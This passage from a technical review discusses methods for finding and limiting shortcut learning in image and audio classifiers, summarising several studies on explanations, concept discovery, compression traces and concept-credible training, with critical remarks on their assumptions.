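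Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three shortcuts, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On simple drawn shapes, the classifier was right 71% to 74% of the time with concept explanations, 72% to 83% with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training pictures.

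The result doesn't quite apply to unknown shortcuts, though, because the classifier had learned from explanations of 70 networks with the same shortcut it had to detect. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't train those networks.

### Shortcuts that people see but accept

Listing a shortcut helps only if people object to it. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation for each verdict was five other photographs to which the AI supposedly responded in the same way. A feature such as the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same in all five if the AI used it, and varied otherwise.

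On a 100-point scale, participants rated the AI higher when the explanation kept the distance the same (60.1) than when it varied (48.5). They also preferred explanations that kept the pictured person's direction and activity the same. For the background, which had nothing to do with the danger, the ratings were 55.0 and 53.6, not a significant difference. The background changed the average rating by less than five points for 40 of the 59 participants. Another 14 preferred the same background and only 5 preferred a varied one, even though all 59 had watched a video explaining that overly similar explanations raise doubts about whether the AI will work on other pictures.

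When the distance varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Müller and Klausing see this as rewarding a shortcut, because the AI then seemed to use the background instead of the distance. They also suggest that people may have judged whether a feature mattered for danger, not whether the AI used it. A more charitable explanation is that people thought the repeated background was a coincidence, because all the photographs came from one railway test site. The participants were novices, and railway or AI experts might respond differently.

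An earlier study with 33 people, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), had a similar result. Explanations that showed people on the tracks doing various things were rated lower than ones that matched the original action exactly, and no higher than ones that all showed the same wrong action. People seem to prefer a close match, even when variety would show that the AI has learned something more general.

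These results contrast with earlier studies in which concept explanations helped people find biases. Müller and Klausing point out that those studies mostly isolated a single feature, such as a watermark. A repeated background is harder to notice because people have to compare whole scenes.

### Having models propose the missing concepts

Instead of relying on an auditor's list, some newer methods have models describe what is in the data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* does this for sound:

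1. It divides each recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of them, and estimates which pieces most affect the classifier's output.
2. It silences everything except the most important tenth of the recording.
3. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, and keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

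The paper tested this on five pairs of sounds that naturally occur together. For each pair, it trained one classifier on recordings in which the second sound accompanied the class, and another on recordings without that sound. The table shows accuracy on test recordings with and without the second sound, averaged over recordings of the class and all others.

| Class and second sound | Trained with it: test with / without | Trained without it: test with / without | Name for the second sound |
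|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 | None |

The classifiers trained with the second sound did significantly worse without it in every pair except dogs and clocks, so the paper counts four shortcuts as learned. The method clearly named three of them, and a listener could identify the fourth, wind, from the recordings.

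However, the test compares different recordings, not the same recordings with and without a sound. For birds, the classifier trained without wind also did better on windy recordings, by 0.083, so nearly half of the other classifier's 0.176 loss may only reflect that the recordings without wind were harder. For applause, the bias is in the opposite direction, so the 0.075 loss probably understates how much the classifier uses laughter.

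The method can propose a shortcut that nobody has specified, but the researchers needed to know the second sound to confirm that the classifier used it. For applause without laughter, the method unexpectedly produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The paper attributes "explosion" to a mistake by the audio-language models and "beep" to music that the silencing had cut off. It treats "crowd noise" as a possible shortcut because 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels. Confirming this would require testing the classifier on applause with and without a crowd.

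*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unlisted associations in models that rank pictures by how well they fit a phrase. Another model captions all the pictures, and a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions. The method reports those that are more common among the top-ranked pictures than in the whole collection. When one model ranked face photographs for "person", the share of Asian women was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results than overall, and the share of smiling people was 12.3 points higher.

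The captions contain mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these need not reverse a result. If the captioner mentions a thing in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in how common the thing is. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a true difference of 20 points shows up as 10. This assumes that the captioner makes mistakes equally often in the top-ranked pictures and the rest. That may not hold if both models learned similar associations from similar data.

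They repeated the search on a second set of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, so the associations are less likely to be a quirk of the first set. But like the plain difference, the method can't separate a necktie from the suit worn with it. It would still take a removal test to show which one affects the ranking.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) add such a test to the search in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. A language-model agent proposes a feature that an image model might rely on, then generates or edits pictures to test the idea. Once it reaches a conclusion, it has an image generator make two sets of pictures of the same object, one with the feature and one without. If the image model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets, the agent looks for a better explanation. It usually stops after two to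 four rounds.

The agent found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that a detector for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Ravuru and Srivastava edit text for the same purpose. Generated pictures are a looser test than edits, because everything except the proposed feature can vary. Pictures of classrooms may also contain blackboards and children, so the result supports "classroom" as a description but doesn't show which part of a classroom matters.

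### Traces that nobody can see

All of these methods need a model that can detect the shortcut and describe it in words. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels, similar to the scanner mark in the arthritis example. These traces correlate with what the picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

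Stojnić and colleagues tested whether networks use these traces by giving each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varying how often its pictures had that setting. As the correlation increased, the trained networks did better on test pictures compressed in the same way, but once it was strong, they did noticeably worse on the original test pictures. Both tests used the same photographs, so the content of the photographs can't explain the difference.

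The researchers had to choose compression as the trace to vary, so the experiment can't reveal traces nobody suspected. But networks trained with the compression shortcut also became more sensitive to other traces, such as resizing and the make of camera. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a correction to hide compression settings in existing models, sensitivity to other traces fell too. Blurring, recolouring and removing colour from pictures during training had a similar effect. An auditor who identifies one shortcut may therefore be able to reduce a model's reliance on a group of them.

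### Limiting a shortcut without naming it

*Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) proposes training models to avoid shortcuts that nobody has identified. Its example is also a mobile X-ray scanner. It divides the information in a picture into known concepts $C$, such as bone spurs; useful but unlisted concepts $U$; and the shortcut $S$.

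Suppose the true severity is $C + U$, and $C$ and $S$ are identical in the training data. Any prediction of the form

$$(1-t)\,C + U + t\,S$$

is then perfect in training, whatever the value of $t$. A standard way of choosing among equally good solutions gives $t = 0.5$, so half the credit for the bone spurs goes to the scanner. A bottleneck that uses only $C$ avoids the scanner but loses $U$.

Their first method predicts severity from $C$, then trains a second model on the whole picture to predict the remaining error. This works if $U$ is unrelated to the scanner. But suppose all the quantities are on the same standard scale and $U$ correlates with $C$ at 0.5. The first model predicts $1.5\,C$, leaving an error of $U - 0.5\,C$. Because $C$ and $S$ are identical in training, the second model may learn $U - 0.5\,S$ instead. For a new patient with $C = 1$, $U = 0$ and $S = -1$, the combined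 prediction is 2 when the true severity is 1.

Their second method trains one model on both the known concepts and the activations of an ordinary network. It penalises weights on the activations ($\theta_x$) more than weights on the known concepts ($\theta_c$):

$$J = \lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

If we ignore $U$, a weight of 1 on the bone spurs has a penalty of 1, while the same weight on the scanner has a penalty of 2. The model therefore relies on the known concept when the two predict equally well, but can still use $U$ where it improves accuracy.

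Neither method identifies the shortcut. Both require known concepts that the shortcut doesn't affect. For example, changing the scanner would not change whether a bone spur is present. Both also assume that the scanner provides no further information about severity once the known concepts are taken into account. Wang and colleagues say that the second method allows $U$ and the scanner to be correlated, but this assumption limits the forms that correlation can take. If patients who need the mobile scanner have more of an unlisted sign than their bone spurs would predict, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Wang and colleagues found that their approach can still help when the assumptions fail, but an auditor can't test either assumption without knowing the shortcut.
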